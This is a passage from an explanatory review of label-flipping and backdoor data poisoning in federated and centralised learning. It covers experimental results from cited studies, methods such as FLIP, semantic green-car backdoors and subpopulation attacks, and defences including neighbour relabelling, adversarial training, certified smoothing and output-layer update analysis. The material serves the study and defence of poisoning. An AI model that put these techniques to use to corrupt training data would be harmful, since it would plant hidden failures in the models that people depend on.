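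Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the failure to the server scaling down the malicious update. Extra copies probably added little because they barely change the update once the local model has learned the wrong label. A review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), calls label flipping simple yet effective, but cites this experiment as evidence that averaging may dilute the attack.

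### Losing one class out of ten

The result is very different when more clients are malicious. The founding study of label flipping in federated learning, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020), used two standard ten-class image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). The researchers divided the training images at random among 50 clients, so each had roughly the same mix of classes. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients and took the plain mean of their models. Malicious clients relabelled all their examples of one class as another and otherwise trained normally.

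The table shows how many percentage points of source-class recall the model lost as the malicious share of the 50 clients rose. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| Flip | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs to cats (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trousers to dresses (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
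| Shirts to T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

One malicious client in 50 did almost no damage, and five did moderate damage. The largest losses came when attackers controlled at least 30 per cent of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) examines whether anyone could control so many in practice, for untargeted attacks on production systems.

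With 40 per cent malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so losing all 69.2 points of their recall lowers overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Since it fell by only 3.9, the other classes must have added back about 3 points. Cats probably account for much of this gain, since a model that never predicts "dog" cannot mistake a cat for a dog. The results with 10 per cent malicious clients fit this explanation, as recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs, rose by 3.0 for cats and hardly changed for the other eight classes.

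Overall accuracy is less sensitive to damage in a single class when there are more classes. With 100 equally common classes, a model that started misclassifying every example of one class would lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

The study's figures for small attacks are partly inconsistent. With 10 per cent malicious clients, the loss of recall for coats relabelled as shirts is about 20 per cent in the text but 9.96 in a table. For airplanes relabelled as birds, the loss is 10.2 points in one table and 6.3 in another. The general pattern holds despite these discrepancies, but differences of a few points between attacks mean little.

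This weakens one of the study's conclusions. Tolpegin and colleagues expected the attack to work best on classes that the model already confused, and found that it did not. Without an attack, the model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet the attack often reduced recall more for airplanes. With 10 per cent of participants malicious, however, airplanes lost clearly more recall in one table (10.2 points against 7.9) but about the same in the other (6.3 against 6.1). With 40 per cent malicious, airplanes lost 73 points and dogs 69.2, but dog recall started at 69.2 and could not fall further.

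### Timing and participation

Tolpegin and colleagues also limited the attack to part of the training. When malicious clients took part only before round 75, recall of the source class dropped during those rounds but recovered quickly afterward. By round 200 the model was about as good as an unattacked one, although a few CIFAR-10 runs took another 50 to 100 rounds to recover.

When the attack began at round 75 instead, recall could fall by as much as 40 to 60 points from one round to the next if the later round included three or four more malicious clients, and it rose by similar amounts when the number dropped again. Honest clients seem to erase the error almost as fast as malicious ones create it, which fits the simple model of averaging above. The final model therefore depends heavily on which clients take part at the end. Final source-class recall averaged 12 points lower on CIFAR-10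 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST when the last round included at least one malicious client than when it included none.

With five malicious clients among 50, a random selection of five includes no attacker in 58 per cent of rounds. An average over ten runs could therefore change by several points depending on how many of them had an attacker in the final round. This might explain why the study's tables disagree, but it is hard to reconcile with the standard deviation of at most 1.45 points that Tolpegin and colleagues report for source-class recall in one of them.

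An attacker can increase how often its devices take part in training. Google's phone keyboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and connected to Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. An attacker could keep its own devices plugged in and online at those hours. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this from round 75 onwards by giving each place in a round a 60 to 90 per cent chance of going to a malicious client. With at least 10 per cent of the clients malicious, source-class recall could fall by more than 20 points, and it fell most at the 90 per cent setting. Greater availability made little difference when attackers controlled fewer clients, because they had too few to fill the places, and a single malicious client can supply only one of the five updates in a round.

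The share of malicious clients in the whole population can therefore be misleading. In these experiments, 10 per cent of the clients could supply most, and sometimes all, of the updates in a round.

### When half the clients achieve nothing

In a more recent experiment, a larger share of malicious clients did no damage. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, studied federated fine-tuning, in which clients adapt a model that already works well. They first trained an image classifier centrally to recognise ten kinds of simple sketch, and it reached 97.5 per cent accuracy. They then froze everything except its last layer and had ten clients train that layer for 50 rounds. All ten clients took part in every round, and the server averaged their models, weighted by each client's number of examples. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts.

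Perifanis and Pavlidis ran a trigger backdoor on the same system for comparison. Each malicious client selected non-donut images making up 20 per cent of its training images, turned white a fixed pattern of 32 pixels in one corner of each, and labelled them "donut". For label flipping, the attack success rate is the share of circles classified as donuts; for the backdoor, it is the share of all non-donuts marked with the pattern that are classified as donuts.

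| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled | Success of flipping | Marked images, as a share of all data | Success of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 31 (2.2%) | 0.6% | 242 (2.0%) | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 888 (64.3%) | 12.6% | 843 (6.8%) | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 296 (21.4%) | 0.6% | 1,234 (10.0%) | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 1,381 (100%) | 97.8% | 2,462 (20.0%) | 54.7% |

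In an experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, three malicious clients did more damage by flipping labels than five did. The researchers drew a new set of malicious clients for each run, and the three happened to hold almost two thirds of all the circles, the class whose labels were flipped. The five held only about a fifth, although they supplied half of all the training data. The researchers conclude that the attack's success depends on the share of that class that carries false labels, not on the share of malicious clients. The comparison supports this well, but they ran each setting only once and tested no share between 21.4 and 64.3 per cent, so the results don't show where the attack starts to work.

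Only 12.6 per cent of the circles were misclassified after 64.3 per cent were relabelled as donuts, far fewer than if the most common label simply won. One reason may be that the three clients had only about a third of the weight in the average. The error rate was also still rising slowly when training stopped. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients drawings that the original model found especially hard but tested the attack on ordinary ones, so the false labels may have taught the model mainly about odd-looking circles. The original model had also trained on 403 of the 500 test circles, which may have made those harder to flip.

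The backdoor was more efficient when only some clients were malicious. With three attackers, the two methods altered similar numbers of training examples, but the backdoor succeeded more often and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 for label flipping. This is probably because no honest client had images with the white pattern, so no correct labels directly contradicted the false ones. Honest clients did have correctly labeled circles, which counteracted the flipped ones. When every client was malicious, there were no honest clients' circles to do this, and flipping worked on almost every circle. The backdoor also takes more work, because the attacker must alter images both during training and when using the model.

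In the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, relabelling about 10 per cent of a class reduced recall by several points, whereas relabelling 21.4 per cent of the circles in the sketch experiment had no visible effect. Part of the difference probably comes from how the server selects clients. With five clients per round, one attacker supplies 20 per cent of the average and two supply 40 per cent, so training sometimes ends just after a bad round. With all ten clients in every round, the malicious share never changes. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The CIFAR-10 model confused many dogs with cats before any attack, so a small change to the model could alter its predictions on many images. The sketch classifier made few mistakes, and training could adjust only its last layer. The metrics differ too, since recall reflects every kind of error on the source class, while the attack success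 rate includes only circles classified as donuts.

### Results from other systems

Results are similarly mixed in network intrusion detection, where a classifier separates normal traffic from attacks. Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2024) found that flipping can do significant damage, especially when it is targeted, but that the effect depends on the training settings and the data set (*Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning in Collaborative Intrusion Detection*). Their longer version, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (2025), describes effects ranging from severe to highly mitigated.

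At the mild end of that range, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, randomly changed labels at one client in ten and found no significant effect on the server's accuracy. This is expected, since the attack changed labels at random and involved only a small share of clients.

The damage also depends on how the server combines the clients' models. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), one of three clients flipped 60 per cent of its labels. That client's accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, but the global model's accuracy stayed stable. The server collects the clients' decision trees into one large forest instead of averaging weights, so the attacker's trees do not alter the honest ones. The result is encouraging for such forests but is little evidence of how systems that average neural networks would fare.

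Heterogeneous data may explain some of the more damaging results. In *Cost-TrustFL* (2025), 30 per cent of the clients trained on randomly permuted labels, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging fell from 89.1 to 68.3 per cent. The clients held different mixes of classes, so the malicious ones may have held most of the examples of some classes. If every client had held the same mix, about 70 per cent of each class would still have been correctly labelled, and by the simple majority argument the damage should have been much smaller. The malicious clients also made five passes through their data before each averaging step, which gave their models more time to drift towards the false labels.

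*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested label flipping on CIFAR-100 with 200 clients, at two levels of heterogeneity between clients. The server used a robust aggregation rule that learns how much weight to give each client. When the malicious share rose from 10 to 40 per cent, accuracy fell by 4.8 points (from 42.3 to 37.5 per cent) with milder heterogeneity and by 10.6 points (from 32.1 to 21.5 per cent) with stronger heterogeneity. Accuracy under some other robust rules dropped to about 1 per cent even with milder heterogeneity, which is no better than guessing among the 100 classes.

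In a heterogeneous system, an attacker may gain more from controlling the right clients than from controlling many. For instance, if one hospital treats most of the patients with a rare disease, false labels from that hospital alone could damage the model's ability to diagnose it, because the other hospitals have few correct examples to counteract them.

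## What changes when the relabelled samples share a pattern?

An attacker can also restrict its flips to examples that share a feature. For example, it might relabel only green cars as birds. The model can then learn to classify green cars as birds while staying accurate on everything else, including other cars. This takes few flips, because they only have to outnumber the correct labels within one small group.

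Suppose an attacker can change 30 labels from "car" to "bird" in CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of cars. If the attacker picks 30 cars at random, 0.6 per cent of the cars are mislabelled, and correct labels dominate in any group of similar cars. If the attacker instead picks the green cars, and there are exactly 30 of them, every green car is mislabelled. All 30 images push the model's weights towards "bird", and their effects add up on the weights that respond to green, the feature they share. They also share wheels and windows, but thousands of correctly labelled cars counteract the effect on those features.

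The model must be flexible enough to represent the exception. A deep network can respond to the combination of green and car, but a linear classifier with a single weight for greenness would raise the "bird" score for every green thing. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) found that attacks on small groups generally did more damage to larger models. They suggest that larger models may learn more boundaries specific to one group.

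### Three patterns in pictures of cars

Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose three features in CIFAR-10 that an attacker could use without making new pictures: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). They relabelled all of these images as birds. They divided the training images among 100 clients but gave every image with the chosen feature to the attacker. Each of the attacker's training batches mixed 20 of these images with 44 correctly labelled ones, so that the attacker's model learned to tell them apart. The researchers also added slight random noise to the relabelled images to help the model generalise. This changes the inputs as well as the labels, although the feature was already there.

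Overall accuracy hardly registers such an attack. If the affected group makes up a share g of the test set, the model gets a further fraction s of that group wrong, and accuracy elsewhere falls by c, then overall accuracy falls by

gs + (1 − g)c.

If green cars are as common in the test set as in the training set, about six of its 10,000 images show one. Misclassifying all six lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 percentage points if nothing else changes. Recall for cars, the measure that exposes a dogs-to-cats attack, falls by only 0.6 points. To notice the problem, an engineer would have to guess that colour was the shared feature and then test green cars separately.

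The small number of images also limits the evidence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held out three images of each pattern and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of them. Jagielski and colleagues object that the attack targeted specific images and that nobody tested it on held-out green cars. Their objection is not quite right, since the attacker never trained on the three test images, but results on copies of three cars are weak evidence about green cars in general.

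### Labels alone, or inputs as well

The green-car attack is a semantic backdoor, which makes the model err on unmodified inputs that share a natural feature, whereas a trigger backdoor needs the attacker's mark on the input. An attacker can also relabel rare inputs, which are unlike most of their class, such as digits in unusual handwriting. This overlaps with the semantic backdoor, since green cars are also rare.

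Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, cover all of these with one formula. The attacker wants a model that minimises

Σ loss(x, y) + Σ loss(φ(x), τ(y)),

where the first sum runs over ordinary examples and the second over the attacked ones. The function τ replaces the label and φ alters the input. If φ leaves the input as it is, false labels are all the attacker needs. All the attacks in this table use false labels, but they differ in what else the attacker has to change.

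| Attack | Training images | Images at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic backdoor, existing feature (green cars) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Semantic backdoor, added object (an unusual hat) | New or edited | Object present in the scene |
| Ordinary trigger backdoor | Marked | Marked |
| Label-only trigger backdoor | Unchanged | Marked |
| Relabelled rare inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a semantic backdoor is the more dangerous kind because the attacker needs no access to the input at test time. For example, if a car's vision system has learned to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign, every billboard with that advertisement triggers the error. An attacker who wants to control the timing can choose an object that only they possess.

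Photographing enough training examples of such an object can take a lot of work, and one face recognition data set required more than 3,000 photographs. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes how an attacker can instead use public image collections, where many pictures show two or more objects together. The attacker picks one object as the trigger and relabels the pictures that contain it. Models trained on the relabelled subsets were vulnerable.

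Papers draw the line between "label flipping" and "backdoor" differently. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) classifies label flipping as tampering with data alone and backdoors as tampering with both data and updates. It therefore lists an attack by Wang and others on rare inputs under label flipping, although many papers call it a backdoor. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) reserves "backdoor" for attacks with an added trigger and uses "triggerless poisoning" for those that change predictions on clean images. By that definition, the green-car attack is not a backdoor. *Fragile Giants* (2024) defines a "label flipping subpopulation poisoning attack", which targets a whole group of inputs, making it broader than an attack on single inputs but narrower than an attack on overall accuracy.

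Jagielski and colleagues use "label flipping" for adding new examples with wrong labels rather than relabelling existing ones, so the correctly labelled originals stay in the training set. An attacker who can relabel the originals might need fewer examples, because the originals would no longer counteract the wrong labels.

### Why a shared pattern fades

In federated learning, honest clients keep training the model after the attacker has left. If some of them have correctly labelled images of green cars, their updates directly counteract the exception. Confident errors produce by far the largest gradients, so even a few of these images can have a large effect. If no honest client has any, the exception weakens only as a side effect of training on other images.

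For this reason, Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker all the images with the pattern. They say the attack still works when honest clients hold data with similar features, but the backdoor fades faster. In their experiments, which also scaled up the attacker's update, the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one. They suggest this is because green cars are closer to the honest clients' data. This explanation remains a plausible guess, because they did not vary how common each feature was on its own.

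Something similar happened in a model that predicts the next word of a sentence. Backdoors faded faster when the opening words were common, as in "like driving", or when the word the attacker wanted it to predict was relatively infrequent, as with "Jeep". In that model, 94 per cent of the weights belonged to individual words, and each client changed only the weights of words in its own data. Many training rounds could therefore pass without any honest client changing the weights that a rare opening relied on.

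Xie and colleagues report more direct evidence from the study of rare inputs. The attack worked best when the attacker held most of the rare examples, and honest updates erased it as honest clients held more of them. An attacker who uses a common pattern can therefore affect many inputs, but honest clients will correct it sooner than they would a rare one. A rare pattern seldom matters unless the attacker can make it appear on demand.

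The effect of generic flips also fades quickly, as in the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, where every honest client held correctly labelled examples of the source class. In centralised training, the effect of both kinds of flip persists while the false labels stay in the data set, because every retraining reuses them.

### Planting a trigger through labels alone

Jha, Hayase and Oh showed that an attacker who can change only labels can still plant a trigger backdoor, which ordinarily requires marked training images. In their main experiment, the attacker wants the model to classify any truck with a chosen mark as a deer, though no training image carries the mark. Their method, FLIP, chooses the labels in three steps.

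1. The attacker trains "expert" models on a private copy of the data to which it has added marked trucks labelled "deer", and saves their weights at each stage of training.
2. From a saved stage, it computes two gradient steps. One uses the expert's own batch of examples. The other uses the same batch with the marks removed and with labels that the attacker can adjust continuously. It adjusts the labels to bring the results of the two steps closer together.
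3. It scores each image by how far the highest score for a wrong class exceeds the score for the true class. It then flips the images with the highest scores, each to its preferred wrong class.

The quantity that the second step minimises is

‖θ_expert − θ_labels‖² / ‖θ_expert − θ_start‖²,

where θ_start is the saved set of weights and the other two are the weights after each step. If this were zero throughout, training on clean images with the adjusted labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, and rounding the labels to whole classes makes it worse.

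The method works because each changed label alters the gradient in a direction that depends on the image, so a suitable combination of changes can approximate the gradient that marked images would have produced. Choosing images that resemble the mark is not enough. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the images whose pixels best matched the mark, the attack was about as weak as relabelling random trucks as deer. Both needed roughly ten times as many flips as FLIP.

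The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The marks were a faint wave pattern across the whole image, a small patch in each of the four corners, and three altered pixels. The clean accuracy figures are for the wave pattern.

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy | Success, wave | Success, patches | Success, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
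| 150 (0.3%) | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

Flipping 2 per cent of the labels made the wave pattern succeed almost every time and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The three-pixel mark never worked well. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) repeated the wave attack with 1,500 flips and got nearly the same result, 99.7 per cent success and 89.5 per cent accuracy. Its version of the patch attack succeeded only 32.4 per cent of the time, but it used a patch in one corner instead of four.

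FLIP does not require the flips to come from any particular class, but Dey and Islam counted 1,297 trucks among the 1,500 relabelled images, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". The attack relabelled about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, so it resembles an ordinary source-to-target flip with carefully chosen examples. If the whole loss of accuracy at 1,000 flips came from trucks, their recall would fall by 17 points, so checking accuracy class by class might reveal a loss that is hard to see in the overall figure.

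Sources disagree about how much the attacker must know about the victim's model. According to Jha and colleagues, 1,500 labels chosen using one network achieved 98 per cent success against a larger one, and 40 per cent when the victim only retrained the last layer of a big pretrained model. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same attack, FLIP, highly sensitive to the victim's architecture. Across six data sets, exceeding 50 per cent success often lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. However, the mark in that study had to work on images of every class, which Jha and colleagues also found harder than a mark for trucks alone.

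### Features that are already in the data

An attacker who can choose the trigger can pick one that some training images already have. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a data set in which every picture taken on a cloudy day has the same false label, so the model may learn to give that label whenever the sky is cloudy. The paper's experiments use a less visible feature, a weighted sum of the pixels in a small square at the bottom right of the image. The attacker ranks the training images by this sum and relabels the top 5 per cent as one class.

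According to the paper, the feature should be about as common as the number of labels the attacker can change. If it is more common, the remaining images with the feature keep their true labels, which contradict the false ones. If it is much rarer, the model has too few examples to learn a general rule. The feature must also be easy to add to an image at test time, and simple enough that the model learns it before some other regularity in the flipped examples.

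On CIFAR-10, a standard network gave the attacker's label to 89.9 per cent of test images that naturally had the feature, and to 48.2 per cent of images that the attacker had edited slightly to add it. The paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight, but the first figure implies that about 4 per cent of all test images received the false label. Xu and colleagues identify this as a general problem for label-only backdoors, because the feature that the relabelled images share also occurs in ordinary test images, and the model gets some of those wrong. More flips therefore tend to reduce accuracy more.

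One attack uses a feature so distinct that very few flips suffice. The attacker trains an image generator to produce two visibly different versions of each class, for example with different background colours, and a second network to tell the versions apart. The second network then scores the real training images, and the attacker relabels those that most resemble one version. On CIFAR-10, relabelling 0.5 per cent of the images outside the target class, or about 225, gave a 97.9 per cent success rate and lowered accuracy by less than one point. At test time, however, the attacker must pass the image through the generator and supply its true class, so this is a trigger backdoor and requires control of the input.

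### Sunglasses and blue caps

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested natural features in federated learning with an attack called SABLE, which goes beyond label flipping because the attacker also edits the training images. In one task, a model classified the hair colour of celebrities as black, blond, brown or grey. The attacker used an image-editing model to put sunglasses on some faces and labelled all the edited faces "black hair". In the other task, the attacker added a small blue cap above stop signs and labelled them as a different traffic sign.

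Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. Each malicious client held 300 edited faces among 1,000 images, or 100 edited stop signs among 500. SABLE adds terms to the local training objective, so Herath and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on the same kind of mixed data, without scaling the update. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success when the server simply averaged the models.

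| Task and network | Accuracy, honest clients only | Ordinary training: accuracy, success | SABLE: accuracy, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 85.2%, 77.2% | 84.5%, 81.3% |
| Hair colour, VGG-16 | 84.3% | 87.0%, 91.6% | 87.0%, 91.7% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 96.8% | 94.5%, 96.6% | 97.4%, 100.0% |

With plain averaging, the edited images and false labels accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect. The differences between SABLE and ordinary training were smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy sometimes rose when the malicious clients joined, probably because they also contributed correctly labelled images.

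A quarter of the clients is a large share, and these results are weak evidence about systems with thousands of phones. The researchers also edited the test images, so the experiment does not show that real sunglasses would have the same effect. The traffic-sign result is easier to interpret, because an unattacked model rarely mistakes a stop sign for something else, while a person in sunglasses may well have black hair already.

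### Patterned and generic flips compared

Studies that compare patterned and unpatterned label flips on the same data find that patterned flips need fewer examples. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that adding examples with flipped labels from one small cluster cut a linear classifier's accuracy on that cluster to 2.8 per cent. The method became steadily less effective as the targeted group grew, and was much less effective when that group was the entire population.

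Jagielski and colleagues found the same in deep networks. They divided CIFAR-10 images into 100 clusters and attacked each in turn. Adding 126 mislabelled examples to a training set of 25,000 raised the error on one cluster by 74 percentage points. Error rose by an average of 62 points on the five worst-hit clusters and by about 1.3 points on all other images. These are the worst results, so the rise on a typical cluster was smaller. The attack worked better when images were clustered by how the network represented them than by their pixels. In a smaller network, the average rises were 33 and 19 points respectively.

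They also prove that if a learner decides each group separately, the number of false labels an attacker needs depends on the size of the group, and correct labels in other groups do not raise that number. Real networks share weights between groups, so they fit this assumption only partly. No cluster in the experiments fell to zero accuracy.

Generic flips do more total damage because they can ruin a model's accuracy on a whole class or overall, while patterned flips concentrate the harm on samples that share the pattern, which sometimes represent a particular group of people. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a model that predicts income from census data and lowered its accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent.

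Patterned flips are as visibly wrong as any others, but there are fewer of them. An inspector who checks 1,000 random images out of 50,000 has a 45 per cent chance of seeing at least one of 30 flipped cars, and would probably take it for an honest error. With 1,000 flips, as in the stronger FLIP attack, the same inspector would see about 20.

How well automated checks find flipped labels depends on the features they use to compare images. Dey and Islam tested a FLIP attack that made a model classify marked dogs as cats, scoring each image by how many of its nearest neighbours had a different label. When they measured closeness with the poisoned model's own features, a flipped image scored as more suspicious than an unflipped one only 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. With features from a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, the figure was 97 per cent.

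## Why are flipped labels comparatively easy to detect, and when are they missed?

A flipped label is easy to detect when the defender can compare it with evidence that contradicts it. In a central data set, it usually disagrees with the labels of similar examples. In federated learning, the server never sees the labels, but false ones change a small and predictable part of a client's update, often in the opposite direction from honest training. Defenders miss flipped labels when they measure something else, such as overall accuracy, or when few correctly labeled examples or honest updates contradict the false labels.

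### Comparing a label with its neighbours

Searching for unusual inputs helps little against label flipping because the attacker does not change the inputs. Paudice and colleagues note that removing outliers works against other poisoning attacks but gives limited protection against label flipping. Their defence compares each label with the labels of similar inputs.

1. For each training example, find the k other examples whose features are closest to its own.
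2. Find the most common label among these neighbours, and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share reaches a threshold η, set somewhere between 0.5 and 1, give the example the neighbours' label. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Optionally, repeat the process until no label changes.

Suppose an attacker flips 20 per cent of the labels at random in a region where every example truly belongs to one class. A single neighbour has the wrong label 20 per cent of the time, but the majority label among nine neighbours is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Giving each example the majority label of its nine neighbours would therefore remove about nine tenths of the errors.

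Paudice and colleagues tested the repair against their greedy attack, which they expected to flip examples far from the decision boundary. Neighbouring examples' labels agree most there, so the flips that do the most harm to a linear classifier are also among the easiest to undo. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the repaired data gave about the same error as clean data on breast cancer diagnoses and spam, and a very slightly higher error on handwritten digits. Without the repair, the same flips multiplied the error by 2.8 to 6.

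These tests used two classes and η = 0.5. With two classes, at least half of an example's neighbours always share a label, so the threshold never prevents a change and every example takes the majority label around it. This repairs many flips but also overwrites correct labels where the classes overlap. If 60 per cent of the examples near the boundary belong to one class, the method tends to relabel the other 40 per cent. Paudice and colleagues expected these mistakes to do little harm because they would affect both classes about equally, and the error on unattacked data did rise only slightly. A higher threshold preserves more correct labels but leaves more false ones in place. They chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not alter.

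Later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) compared several defences on an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents and on film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. They flipped labels far from the decision boundary in the crescent data and labels with a strong influence on the model in the reviews. The table shows the final test accuracy of an SVM with no defence, with neighbour relabelling, and with their own method, FLORAL.

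| Data | Labels flipped | No defence | Relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0% | 96.8% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Crescents | 20% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Crescents | 25% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 76.8% |
| Reviews | 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Reviews | 25% | 88.9% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| Reviews | 40% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 86.4% |

Relabelling lowered performance on the crescents by almost nine points when there was no attack. On the reviews with 40 per cent of labels flipped, it left the classifier 15 points worse than no defence. This was probably because false labels outnumbered true ones in parts of the data, so the method spread them to examples that were still correctly labelled. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Bal and colleagues had set the method's threshold to suit the share of flipped labels.

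### Limiting the harm without finding the flips

FLORAL is a form of adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns. It does not try to identify false labels before training. An SVM assigns each training example a number that measures how strongly the example influences the decision boundary. In each round, FLORAL ranks the examples by this number, flips the labels of a random half of a top-ranked group, and adjusts the classifier by one gradient step. The flips change from round to round, which makes the classifier less dependent on any one label. If the data already contain false labels, some of these flips restore the true ones. Bal and colleagues found that this corrected 25 to 35 per cent of the poisoned labels.

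FLORAL beat an ordinary SVM by over nine points on the crescents with 20 per cent of labels flipped, but by only about half a point on the reviews, even with 40 per cent flipped. RoBERTa, a language model that Bal and colleagues trained directly on the flipped review labels, fell to 77.2 per cent. So most of FLORAL's advantage over RoBERTa came from using an SVM on the language model's features, and little came from adversarial training.

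Neither method says how many flips a classifier can withstand. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, provide that guarantee separately for each prediction. Imagine training a huge number of classifiers on the same data, each time flipping every label at random with probability q, and letting them vote on one test input. If an attacker changes a few labels beforehand, the random flips partly mask the difference. When the winning class has a share p of the votes, the attacker cannot change the outcome with r flips as long as

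r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))].

With p = 0.99, the formula guarantees that the prediction will not change under up to 19 flips at q = 0.4, but at q = 0.1 it does not guarantee this for even one flip. More noise makes each label matter less, but it also lowers p, because the classifiers learn from worse data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares, whose score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend only on the inputs, so a formula can bound the share of votes. The input features must come from a network that did not learn from the suspect labels, because flipped labels could otherwise corrupt the features too.

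On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change more than 99 per cent of an undefended classifier's predictions by flipping at most 23 labels for each prediction. Against the same number of flips, the protected classifier was guaranteed to be right on 81.3 per cent of the test images. The protection covers a smaller share of the data on a harder task. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, half the test predictions were correct and guaranteed against 175 flips, or 0.35 per cent of the labels. The stronger label-only trigger attacks in the previous section flipped 1,000 labels. The guarantee also reduces ordinary accuracy, for example from 99.1 to 94.5 per cent in telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

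### The mark on the output layer

In federated learning, the server cannot compare examples with their neighbours because it receives updates rather than examples, as Tolpegin and colleagues point out. However, the gradient formula from the first section shows where in an update to look, since each class's output weights change in proportion to that class's entry of p − t. Suppose a model with three classes gives an example of class 1 the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and an attacker relabels it as class 2.

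| Label | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Length of p − t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (class 1) | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Flipped (class 2) | 0.98 | −0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The false label reverses the sign of the entries for the source and target classes and makes them far larger in magnitude, but the entry for class 3 stays the same. The flip therefore shows in two sets of weights that the server can find in every update.

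The difference between honest and flipped gradients also becomes clearer during training. When an untrained model gives ten classes equal probability, p − t has length 0.95 for either label, and only its direction differs. The lengths diverge, as in the table, once the model becomes confident. If the attack starts to work, the model becomes less sure about the source class and the honest gradients grow again, but they still point the opposite way from the flipped ones.

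To measure the effect, Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a large image network on its CIFAR-10 data twice, once with true labels and once with its cat images relabelled as dogs.

| Part of the update | Length, true labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
| Output weights for cats and dogs | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
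| Output weights for the other eight classes | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The updates with and without flipped labels are almost identical as a whole. In the weights for cats and dogs, however, flipping the labels nearly tripled the update's length and turned its direction by more than 90 degrees. This difference barely shows in the whole update because only about 5,000 of the network's roughly 11 million weights belong to the output layer. Much of the large total length may also come from running averages of internal signals, which such networks store alongside their weights and which hardly depend on the labels.

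### Sorting clients by their updates

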